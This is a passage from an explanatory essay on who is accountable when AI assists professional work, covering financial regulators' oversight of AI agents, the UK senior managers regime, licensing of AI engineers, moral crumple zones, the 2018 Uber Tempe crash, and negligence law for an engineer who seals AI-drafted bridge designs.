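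Both institutions explained their reasoning the following month. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said in the speech *Agents of change* that a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Breeden suggested that autonomous agents might need more sophisticated accountability frameworks, because regulators had not designed the existing ones with such agents in mind.

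The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance similarly notes, according to The Asian Banker, that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. Suppose a bank's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day with 300 steps each. If a person needed ten seconds to approve each step, the bank would need more than 100 full-time reviewers, and ten seconds might not be enough to understand anything.

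For such agents, the draft points to a "human-in-command", who decides how much the AI may do by itself, sets its limits and manages its overall effects. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also makes a firm's board and senior managers responsible for governing AI. For example, they might prohibit fully automated decisions in critical business areas or require human approval for payments above a certain value. The draft recommends that staff who didn't develop a system monitor it after deployment, and that firms investigate reviewers who approve everything.

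People can also approve the rules an AI follows instead of each decision, much as an engineer can approve a standard design for a retaining wall. In one of the draft's case studies, a large bank uses an AI agent to find new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. Analysts approve every rule, and the rules then apply to millions of payments no analyst sees. The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the case study can't show how much of the fall the agent caused.

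Firms had already expressed doubts. In a summary of roundtables held in February, the Bank of England (2026) recorded that the rise of AI agents was challenging the idea of a human in the loop. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that industry members called the approach widely used but not always practical, and suggested more use of simulations that anticipate what could go wrong. Firms have a financial interest in this question because they save money when they need fewer reviewers.

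The final international guidance, published in October, gives human approval more weight than the May remarks might suggest. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the guidance calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The same warning applies to comparing an AI to an engineering intern.

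Human approval thus remains, but only for selected decisions. In a design office, unsurveyed soil or a span outside the firm's tested range might trigger it. An AI can't flag a load it has overlooked, so a firm would do better to base its triggers on facts that a person or ordinary software can check.

### The UK senior managers regime

Britain already holds named executives accountable for work they never personally approve. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by saying they didn't know what was happening below them. The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

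The regime works as follows:

1. A firm proposes someone for a senior role, and a regulator must approve the appointment.
2. A written statement sets out which parts of the business that person is responsible for.
3. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can investigate the manager as well as the firm.
4. To penalise the manager under this duty, the regulator must show that he or she failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

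The regulator can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. A manager is not automatically guilty when an AI makes a mistake, and neither is an engineer under PEGNL's guideline.

A failure of ordinary banking software shows what "reasonable steps" can mean. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca had not built the platform or approved individual transactions, but the PRA found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready to run the platform. Under such a regime, an engineering director who relied on an AI developer's assurances when buying a design tool could be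 in a similar position.

Several managers may have to answer for the same system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager is unlikely to escape responsibility for AI in their own department by pointing to colleagues in charge of technology or risk. This should discourage managers from treating AI as somebody else's problem, but it could also lead each to assume that another has tested the system.

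Some respondents to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) objected that managers would have to answer for systems they don't fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand the systems. That expectation is easier to defend if understanding a system means knowing where it fails and what limits it needs.

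Managers still have little guidance on how much they must do. The FCA's Mills Review of AI left the regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects clarification on autonomous AI. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The first phase of separate reforms, set out in the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026), mostly concerns appointments and procedures. Larger changes will need legislation.

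### Managers and signatories compared

A senior manager is accountable for decisions that an engineer's seal on a single design doesn't cover, such as which AI tool the firm uses, how it trains reviewers and how long they get for each review. If 200 designs contain the same error, those decisions are a more likely cause than 200 separate lapses of attention. But a manager can't find a load case missing from a particular drawing. Someone with the right knowledge still has to check each drawing, unless the firm has good evidence that the check is unnecessary.

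It is less clear which arrangement deters carelessness better. A signatory knows which document could end their career, but may have no power to get more time or a second reviewer. A manager has that power but may not expect to be sanctioned. Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of his bank's. The regulator also has to prove what a reasonable manager would have done, which is difficult when there is no agreed way to test a new kind of AI. A ban from the industry would probably deter managers more than a fine the size of Abarca's, if they believed regulators would impose it.

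Neither the senior manager nor the delegated signatory is naturally independent of commercial pressure. The senior manager often sets the sales target or the deadline, so giving that person sole control over safety would be unwise. The signatory works for someone who sets those targets or deadlines. Boeing's delegated representatives had formal authority to refuse approval, yet many perceived pressure. A signatory is more independent if the regulator has a say in the appointment, the employer can't remove them for refusing, and they can find similar work elsewhere. A maintenance engineer with a portable licence can find such work more easily than someone whose authority is delegated through a company.

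Naming senior managers in advance makes it harder to choose someone junior to blame after an accident. If US law had required Boeing to name an executive responsible for the safety of flight controls, investigators could have asked that person why nobody simulated a failed sensor, though they would still have had to find out who knew what. A senior manager can also become a scapegoat, particularly a technology chief whose budget the rest of the board refused to increase. Minutes recording the refusal would help that manager show that they had taken reasonable steps, and would direct attention to those who refused.

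An engineering regulator could combine the two by keeping the seal for bridges and also requiring each firm to name a director responsible for its use of AI. If the footbridge failed, the engineer would explain the missing load case and the director would explain the two-hour review. This would add paperwork, and small firms would gain little because their director and engineer are often the same person.

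### Licensing the people who build AI

Some proposals would hold the people who build AI professionally accountable, as well as those who approve its outputs. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) argues that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to show competence and follow mandatory technical and ethical standards, and they would face malpractice claims or the loss of their livelihood for substandard work. The profession would police itself, as the medical profession does.

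Sharma argues that regulators and courts act too late and that companies have strong reasons to release products too early. Hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing and managing COVID-19 appeared within months in 2020. Evaluators found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them and concluded that none was ready for patients, but some hospitals were already using them. A licensed engineer could have refused to release such a tool, and the employer would have had trouble finding another licensed engineer willing to release it.

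NSPE (2023) supports a narrower version, in which people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety would meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE also proposed to NIST, the US standards agency, that one licensed or certified person have the authority to approve or reject a project's process and methods. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would benefit from wider licensing, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

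Licensing AI engineers is difficult partly because nobody has settled what a competent one must do. A structural engineer can check a beam against a building code, and a Qualified Person can compare a batch with its marketing authorisation. No comparable standard specifies how many load cases a design tool may miss, or how to test a model used for thousands of different tasks. Without one, a signature on a model would certify little more than the signatory's opinion. Sharma expects the profession to develop standards after licensing begins. Medicine developed many of its standards this way, but AI methods can change faster than an examination board can write an exam.

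Around 2000, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing software engineers, arguing that the field's knowledge was too immature and that a licence would give the public false assurance. NCEES introduced a licensing examination in software engineering in 2013 and discontinued it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The industrial exemption gave most software engineers no reason to take it, so the low numbers don't show that the examination was bad. Sharma's proposal would fail in the same way unless legislatures removed the exemption for AI work.

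Large teams also make it hard to decide who should sign. A design tool might omit wind loads because one group chose poor training examples, another rewarded short answers and a third hid the warnings in the product's menus. Each group could have done its own task competently. A single signatory could take responsibility for the release, as the Qualified Person does for a batch that many people made. NSPE's proposal to NIST was similar. To be more than someone to blame, that person would need access to every team's evidence and the power to delay the launch.

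Licensing can also keep capable people out. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that US workers with licences earned about 18% more than similar workers without them. The difference could reflect better skills, restricted competition or both. A large AI developer could pay for staff training and examinations more easily than a start-up could. Established engineers might write standards that favoured their own methods. Developers in other countries could keep selling unlicensed work unless the law also controlled imports.

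NSPE's focus on public safety would reduce this burden, because someone who builds a film recommendation system wouldn't need a licence. But that focus is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developers may not know it will be used to design a footbridge. A legislature could instead require a licensed signatory at the company that adapts the model and sells it as a structural design tool. That company knows what the tool is for, can test it against building codes and can warn engineers about the load cases it tends to miss. The signatory couldn't inspect everything inside the underlying model, but could refuse to release a tool that failed those tests.

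## When an engineer has enough control to be blamed fairly

An engineer who can refuse to release a tool or seal a drawing has some control over what happens next. Some people who approve AI outputs have much less, which is the basis for an argument that accountability without control is unjust:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew or could have found out what was wrong, could have affected the outcome, and had a real chance to refuse.
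2. Some people who approve AI outputs lack at least one of these.
3. Blaming those people is therefore unfair.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only blame and doesn't establish whether licensed engineers are among the people it protects.

### What fair blame requires

Andreas Matthias sets out similar conditions in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsible person knows the relevant facts, can decide freely, and has suitable alternatives. Matthias imagines a NASA technician remotely steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible.

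The knowledge condition has to include what people could have found out, or an engineer could escape blame by never looking at the calculations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. A driver whose tea had been secretly drugged would not be responsible. They also argue that pilots must check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their job. A pilot who skips that check may be responsible for a collision that nobody could have avoided once it was imminent.

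Having a veto doesn't always let someone improve the outcome. Htin describes an AI that detects tumours from patterns too subtle for people to see. A doctor can reject any of its findings but has no way to tell which ones to reject.

A real chance to refuse is harder to define. According to Htin, social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare cases are blamed for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, but they are also blamed if they follow it and it discriminates. Still, a person can have a real chance to refuse even if refusing would have bad consequences for them. A nurse who would lose her job for refusing to give a lethal dose should still refuse, though the threat would make us judge her less harshly if she gave in.

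The experiments on automation bias support the claim that some reviewers lack enough control, but that doesn't excuse everyone who misses an error. A reviewer who catches eight of ten errors could probably have caught either of the other two. Still, nobody can catch all ten just by deciding to, so a reviewer who was trying hard deserves little blame for a single miss.

### The moral crumple zone

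*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names what happens when people ignore these conditions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also tolerated clogged filters for weeks instead of shutting down the reactor. Newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed "human error".

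Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that they were blamed when designers, managers and regulators also had control. She distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because a system's design and certification can direct blame towards its operator. For example, an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has officially worked and only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, an AI developer's contract could require an engineer to verify every output. Any error that reached the building site would then count as the engineer's failure to verify.

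Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display had indicated to technicians that the machine had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. If a footbridge collapsed, reporters could read the engineer's name on the drawings that afternoon, while experts might need months to find out why the AI left out a load case.

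Her cases show how this kind of blame arises but not how often. She also focuses on public perceptions and sets aside theories of legal liability.

### The responsibility gap

In a moral crumple zone, somebody besides the engineer deserves at least part of the blame, whereas in Matthias's responsibility gap nobody has enough control to deserve it.

He argues that machines that learn in service create such gaps. In one example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would do after it changed its own settings, and nobody in the building told it to do this.

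An investigator needs to know whether a case involves a crumple zone or a gap. Mistaking a crumple zone for a gap would excuse a company that should have tested its product. The opposite mistake would lead to a search for a culprit who doesn't exist.

Matthias considers having a human expert verify a machine's answers and take responsibility for them, but rejects the idea because people build such machines for places where experts are unavailable, such as rural clinics without a pathologist. Engineering firms do have experts, and an AI's drawings can wait until one is free. An engineer can therefore take responsibility for the drawings by sealing them, but this is fair only if the engineer is able to check the work.

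The gap may also be smaller than Matthias suggests. He concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. An AI developer may likewise know that its tool sometimes omits load cases, even if it can't predict which ones, and can warn customers or delay the sale. Medsker and Virmani go further, arguing that what looks like a machine's decision always comes from objectives and limits that people chose. That is a good reason to look for human choices after an accident, but it doesn't rule out gaps, because people can choose carefully and still get a result nobody could have foreseen.

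### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions that can apply to any autonomous system.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A bridge design tool would fail in the same way if it added crowd loads only when the project's name included the word "stadium". Its designs might look right for years, until somebody used it for a bridge beside a concert hall and it left out the crowd loads.

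The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires someone to approve each output. An engineer who sets appropriate limits for a standard retaining wall could have meaningful control over walls they never see, while a clerk who clicks "approve" all day might have none.

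The tracing condition fails if one person has the understanding and another has the responsibility. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with a footbridge if an AI developer knows that the tool omits load cases and the engineer accepts responsibility without knowing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore say that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to find out what a system can do.

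### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver.

The main evidence is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Vasquez's account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

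The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it ignored her earlier positions. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its drivers to watch for them. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second so that the driver could take over. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision.

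The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it knew that drivers broke its phone policy, because it had caught 18 of them in less than a year.

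The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so this ranking is not a judgement about who was most at fault. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of the driver and the system "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

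Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Under her plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

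Vasquez met the conditions for some blame. Uber had trained her for three weeks and banned phone use, and she could have left her phone in her bag. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, so a driver whose attention drifted while she was trying to watch the road would have had a much better excuse.

Elish's concept still fits how the blame was divided. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. Uber's managers had decided how the car would brake, how many people would be in it and how often to check on them. Although Vasquez had more control over her phone use, the managers had more control over the risk.

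### The engineer's right to refuse

Engineers have much more opportunity to prevent harm than a safety driver does. The car kept moving when Vasquez did nothing, whereas nobody may build the footbridge until an engineer seals the drawings. An engineer who doesn't understand the AI's work, or hasn't had time to check it, can withhold the seal. Defenders of strict accountability can therefore reply that engineers who lacked control should have refused. By sealing the drawings, the engineers stated that they had responsible charge, so they can't fairly complain afterwards that they didn't.

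Another part of the reply is that licensed engineers accept responsibility for what they seal in return for an exclusive legal right to do certain work, which protects them from competition. They know these terms when they apply for a licence, and many earn more because they have one.

This is a strong reply to an engineer who knew the review was inadequate, but it is weaker when the engineer gets little from the bargain. Engineers in Britain usually have no exclusive right to practise, and a junior employee may receive only a small share of what a firm earns from the seal. Refusing is also easier for an engineer with savings and other job offers than for one whose visa depends on the employer.

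The right to refuse also can't protect engineers from a danger they have no reason to suspect. An engineer who accepts responsibility for sealed work may have to answer for a hidden fault, but that doesn't mean the engineer was careless to miss it.

### Ten minutes, a hidden fault and a skipped check

Suppose the engineer's employer allows ten minutes instead of two hours to review the footbridge. The engineer may not be able to find the missing load case in that time, but knows it is too short. It is therefore fairer to blame the engineer for sealing the drawings than for missing the load case, and sealing them would deserve criticism even if the bridge never fell.

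The employer deserves blame too, and probably more if it threatened to dismiss anyone who refused. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a thought experiment in which a captain orders a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be. Responsibility traces back to the captain because he left Jim with only terrible options. The engineer has a safe option, since an unsealed drawing doesn't hurt anyone. The threat therefore reduces the engineer's blame without removing it.

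Now suppose the engineer has enough time, but the AI developer conceals a known fault. If the tool omits the combination of crowd and wind on wide decks, the concealment only partly excuses the engineer, who is responsible for choosing load cases and might have caught the omission by making a separate list of them. But suppose the tool slightly underestimates the forces in one rare type of curved deck, and the developer has altered its published test results to hide this. An engineer who tested the tool, made a reasonable separate calculation and still found nothing wrong has done what we can fairly ask. The blame belongs to the developer, which knew about the fault and kept the engineer from discovering it.

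Finally, suppose the engineer has two hours, accurate information about the tool and full authority to reject the design, but seals it unread. This engineer is clearly to blame, having had the chance to find the problem and then correct it or refuse to seal the design. The firm may share the blame if it had records of the engineer approving every design within a minute and nobody asked why. Uber similarly knew that some of its drivers used their phones.

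Real cases will often be less clear. An engineer might spend the full two hours checking carefully and still overlook the load case. Whether this is legally negligent depends on what a reasonable engineer would have done, but morally it is much closer to an honest mistake than to going home early.

### Answering and paying without blame

*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* distinguishes between causal, moral and role responsibility. The engineer whom the developer deceived helped to cause the collapse by sealing the drawings. That engineer isn't morally to blame but still has the duties of the role, such as explaining the decision to the licensing board.

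It is unfair to condemn engineers for what they couldn't control, but it can be fair to make them explain what happened. Accountability without control is therefore not always unjust. Until a board asks, it can't know whether the engineer had ten minutes or two hours for the review. The engineer's answer may also be the best evidence against the employer or the developer.

However, having to answer can itself be a burden. More than five years passed between the Tempe crash and Vasquez's plea. A regulator that wants engineers to speak openly could say at the start that an inquiry is not an accusation, and question the firm and the developer at the same time.

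It can also be fair to make someone pay compensation when they are not to blame. Someone who breaks a leg when the footbridge collapses has the same medical bills whether the engineer was careless or deceived. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, including knowledge, capacity and opportunity. Matthias points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

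The reasons for making someone pay compensation without fault differ from the reasons for blame. They include profiting from the risk, being able to reduce it and being able to insure against it. All of these may apply less to an individual engineer than to the firm or the AI developer. Punishment is harder to justify without fault, because imprisoning a deceived engineer wouldn't compensate anyone who was injured or help the next engineer find a defect that the developer had hidden.

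## When a reviewing engineer is negligent

A pedestrian who breaks a leg when the footbridge falls must usually prove fault to get compensation from the engineer. In US and English law the usual claim is for negligence, which has four parts. The engineer must have owed the pedestrian a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and thereby caused damage that a court will compensate. The standard of care is the skill and diligence that the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession in the same circumstances.

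The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English legal experts, thinks these principles can already deal with most harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which came out in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the taskforce points out that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

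### Who can bring a claim

The injured pedestrian can easily show a duty of care, because any bridge designer can foresee that a collapse will hurt the people on the bridge. The client can sue the engineering firm under their contract. If another engineer notices the missing load case before anyone builds the bridge, the pedestrian has no claim, because nobody has been harmed.

A café owner at the far end of the bridge is in a weaker position. The collapse may cost the café a summer's trade, but courts rarely let people recover purely financial loss in negligence from someone with whom they have no contract. The same accident can cause both recoverable and unrecoverable losses. In Spartan Steel, an English case from 1973, contractors digging up a road cut the cable that supplied a factory and spoiled the metal in its furnace. The factory recovered for the damage to that metal and the profit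 it would have made on it, but not for the profit on four more batches that it couldn't melt while the power was off.

Judges draw this line partly because one mistake can cost thousands of people a little money each. They make exceptions, mainly where a professional took responsibility for advice and somebody reasonably relied on it. American states disagree about whether design drawings qualify. In 1990 Ohio's highest court rejected a flooring contractor's claim against architects. In 2005 Pennsylvania's highest court let a contractor sue an architect with whom it had no contract, over plans that had allegedly misled it about the cost of building a school. Whether the company that builds the footbridge can recover its extra costs from the engineer may therefore depend on the state.

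### Reasonable skill, not a guarantee

After water got into the basement of an extension to its city hall, a Minnesota city argued in 1978 that its architects had implicitly guaranteed a good result. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, holding that people who hire professionals can expect reasonable skill but not perfection. English courts apply a similar test, which Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* summarises. A professional is not negligent if they follow a practice accepted by a responsible body of the profession, as long as that body's opinion withstands logical analysis. The two parts of the test come from the medical cases Bolam and Bolitho.

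A dispute over two offshore wind farms shows that a design can fail even when the designer was not negligent. The contractor followed an international design standard in which one value was wrong by a factor of about ten. The error made the joints in the turbines' foundations seem much stronger than they were, and the joints began to slip. The trial judge found that the contractor had not been negligent, but the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 that it had to pay for the repairs because it had promised in its contract that the foundations would last 20 years. An engineering firm that promises a client a "safe and complete" footbridge could likewise be liable for an AI's hidden error even if its engineer did everything right.

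The seal on the footbridge drawings therefore shows who took responsibility for them, but a claimant must still prove that the engineer was careless, normally with the help of an expert witness. In Texas, for example, anyone who sues an engineer over professional services must generally file a sworn statement from another engineer describing the alleged errors. The expert has to explain what reasonable engineers do, which may be less than the expert would have done.

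Experts have little established practice to draw on when the work involves AI. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US association of engineering companies, interviewed 21 engineering leaders, clients, insurers, lawyers, regulators and technology specialists. The legal and insurance professionals consistently said that liability comes from failing to review AI's work properly, not from the AI's error. That is a sensible reading of negligence law, but a few interviews can't establish how many hours a reasonable engineer spends checking an AI-drafted footbridge design.

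### What counts as a breach

The taskforce's examples of negligent AI use include choosing an unsuitable tool, investigating or testing it inadequately, and failing to verify its output, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). SCL says the guidance is particularly important for architects and surveyors, among others, and the same reasoning would apply to engineers.

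An engineer who let a general chatbot choose the footbridge's loads, when the firm had a tool tested on bridges, would have to justify using the chatbot. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that a court may ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Even a good tool depends on the information the engineer gives it. If the engineer described a 30-metre pedestrian bridge but forgot to mention the stadium next to it, the AI could have worked as intended and the engineer would be the one in breach.

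Deciding how much checking is enough is harder. American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Under the formula, a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, P should be the amount by which it would reduce the probability.

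Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error in 1 design out of 1,000, and a two-hour review catches 60% of these errors. One in 2,500 sealed designs would still be dangerous. A separate 16-hour calculation would catch 90% of the remaining errors and cost $3,200. If each dangerous error causes a $10 million loss, the calculation would prevent an average loss of $3,600 per design, so skipping it would be negligent under the formula. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the calculation would prevent an average loss of only $360, and skipping it would be reasonable. These rates are invented, and a court would have trouble finding the real ones. Courts also usually judge professionals by what their peers do rather than by this arithmetic.

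An engineer who chose a suitable tool, described the site fully and made a reasonable separate calculation isn't negligent for missing an error that such a calculation would not have found. But the engineer couldn't use this defence for every strange output. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that lawyers can no longer call it unimaginable that AI would invent false material.

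Engineers have had similar warnings that AI can leave things out. If the building code lists the combination of crowd and wind loads, an expert witness would struggle to defend an engineer who never checked whether the AI had included it.

### Guidance and company policies as evidence

Courts can use a regulator's guidance on AI as evidence of what reasonable engineers do, but the guidance doesn't normally settle whether an engineer was negligent. An engineer who ignored the licensing board's advice to check that an AI's output was complete would have to explain why. Following the advice would give the engineer a useful defence, though a court could still find that the particular project needed more care. Breaching a safety statute is more serious because, in many US states, the breach can itself establish negligence.

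Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that professional guidance, such as that of Britain's Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, will shape how courts judge these cases. The date of the guidance matters. In a 1954 case about a contaminated anaesthetic, Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A court should likewise judge a review from early 2025 by what engineers knew about AI then, even if the trial takes place in 2029.

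A firm's own policy can also be evidence. If the policy required two engineers to compare every AI-generated list of load cases with their own, and only one did so for the footbridge, the claimant could argue that the firm knew about the danger and considered a second check practical. The firm could reply that its policy was stricter than normal practice. Many US courts admit such policies as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because firms would otherwise have a reason to write weak ones. Having no policy is not much safer, since the claimant can ask why the firm relied on AI without deciding how to check it.

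### Whether a competent review would have found the load case

As well as proving a breach, the pedestrian must show that the bridge would probably not have fallen if the engineer had taken reasonable care. This is the "but for" test, and "probably" means a chance of more than 50%.

The English medical case Bolitho was decided on this point. A hospital doctor negligently failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. A tube in his airway would have prevented the arrest, but the doctor said she would not have inserted one if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether failing to insert a tube would have been negligent. It accepted expert evidence that a competent doctor might not have inserted one, and the claim failed.

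An engineer who sealed the footbridge drawings unread might similarly say, "I would have missed the load case anyway." That wouldn't help if any competent engineer would have found the load case, but it might if the combination of forces was so unusual that many careful engineers would have overlooked it.

The parties could test this by giving the original drawings to ten independent engineers, without telling them that the bridge fell or what was wrong. Suppose six find the missing load case within two hours. A proper review would then probably have found it, so the engineer who sealed the drawings unread probably caused the collapse. But an engineer who spent two careful hours and missed it did no worse than four of the ten, and might not be negligent. The test is imperfect because people who know they are taking part in a lawsuit may look harder than usual.

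Such a test would also reduce hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* treats this bias as a major influence on whether people think a radiologist should have seen something. It quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote about malpractice, on how difficult it is to defend a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out to the jury. A missing load case would look just as obvious in court once somebody had circled the omission on a screen.

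If a reasonable engineer would have refused to seal the drawings after only a ten-minute review, the court has to ask what would have happened next. The firm might have allowed more time, or found another engineer who would seal them in ten minutes.

### When nobody can reconstruct the AI's reasoning

In a claim against the reviewing engineer, it often doesn't matter why the AI left out the load case. The drawings and calculations show it is missing, and the court can decide whether a competent engineer would have noticed. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce similarly thinks that an AI's autonomy often has no bearing on what caused a loss.

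The AI's behaviour matters more if the claimant says the engineer should have tested the tool better. Mills & Reeve report that experts may be able to fill gaps in the evidence by experiment, for example by varying the prompts and seeing what the AI produces. If experts gave the footbridge job to the same version 100 times and it omitted the load case in 70 runs, ten reasonable tests on similar jobs would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If it omitted the load case in only two runs, ten tests would have had an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of finding nothing. The experiment would be much weaker evidence if the supplier had since replaced the model.

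Missing records can count against the person who should have kept them. Mandagere describes an English principle under which a court views the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's breach made the case hard to prove. The taskforce suggests this could apply to a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an AI's output was reliable. An engineer with no notes of the review could therefore be worse off than one whose notes show a sensible check that missed the error.

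English law also relaxes the "but for" test in some cases. Suppose the engineer missed a load case, the contractor fitted weak bolts and the steel supplier delivered poor steel, all negligently. Any two of these faults would have brought down the bridge, but one alone would not. Each party could truthfully say that the bridge would have fallen even without its mistake. Mishcon de Reya explains that a claimant may instead be able to show that each fault materially contributed to the damage, and that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this couldn't apply to AI.

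A rarer exception comes from Fairchild, a 2002 case about workers who developed an asbestos cancer after more than one employer had exposed them to the dust. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the court accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might also lead a court to take a different approach to causation. The footbridge claim probably wouldn't need a different approach, because what a competent reviewer would have noticed is an ordinary question for experts.

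The engineer also couldn't easily argue that the AI made an independent decision that broke the causal link between the poor review and the collapse. The taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually don't relieve a careless adult of liability.

These principles may not reassure somebody deciding whether to sue. In its response to the draft statement, the injury lawyers' association APIL warned that uncertainty about causation would make AI cases very risky for law firms and leave victims struggling to find a lawyer. The final statement includes more on causation, but only a court can remove the uncertainty.

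### Whether not using AI could be negligent

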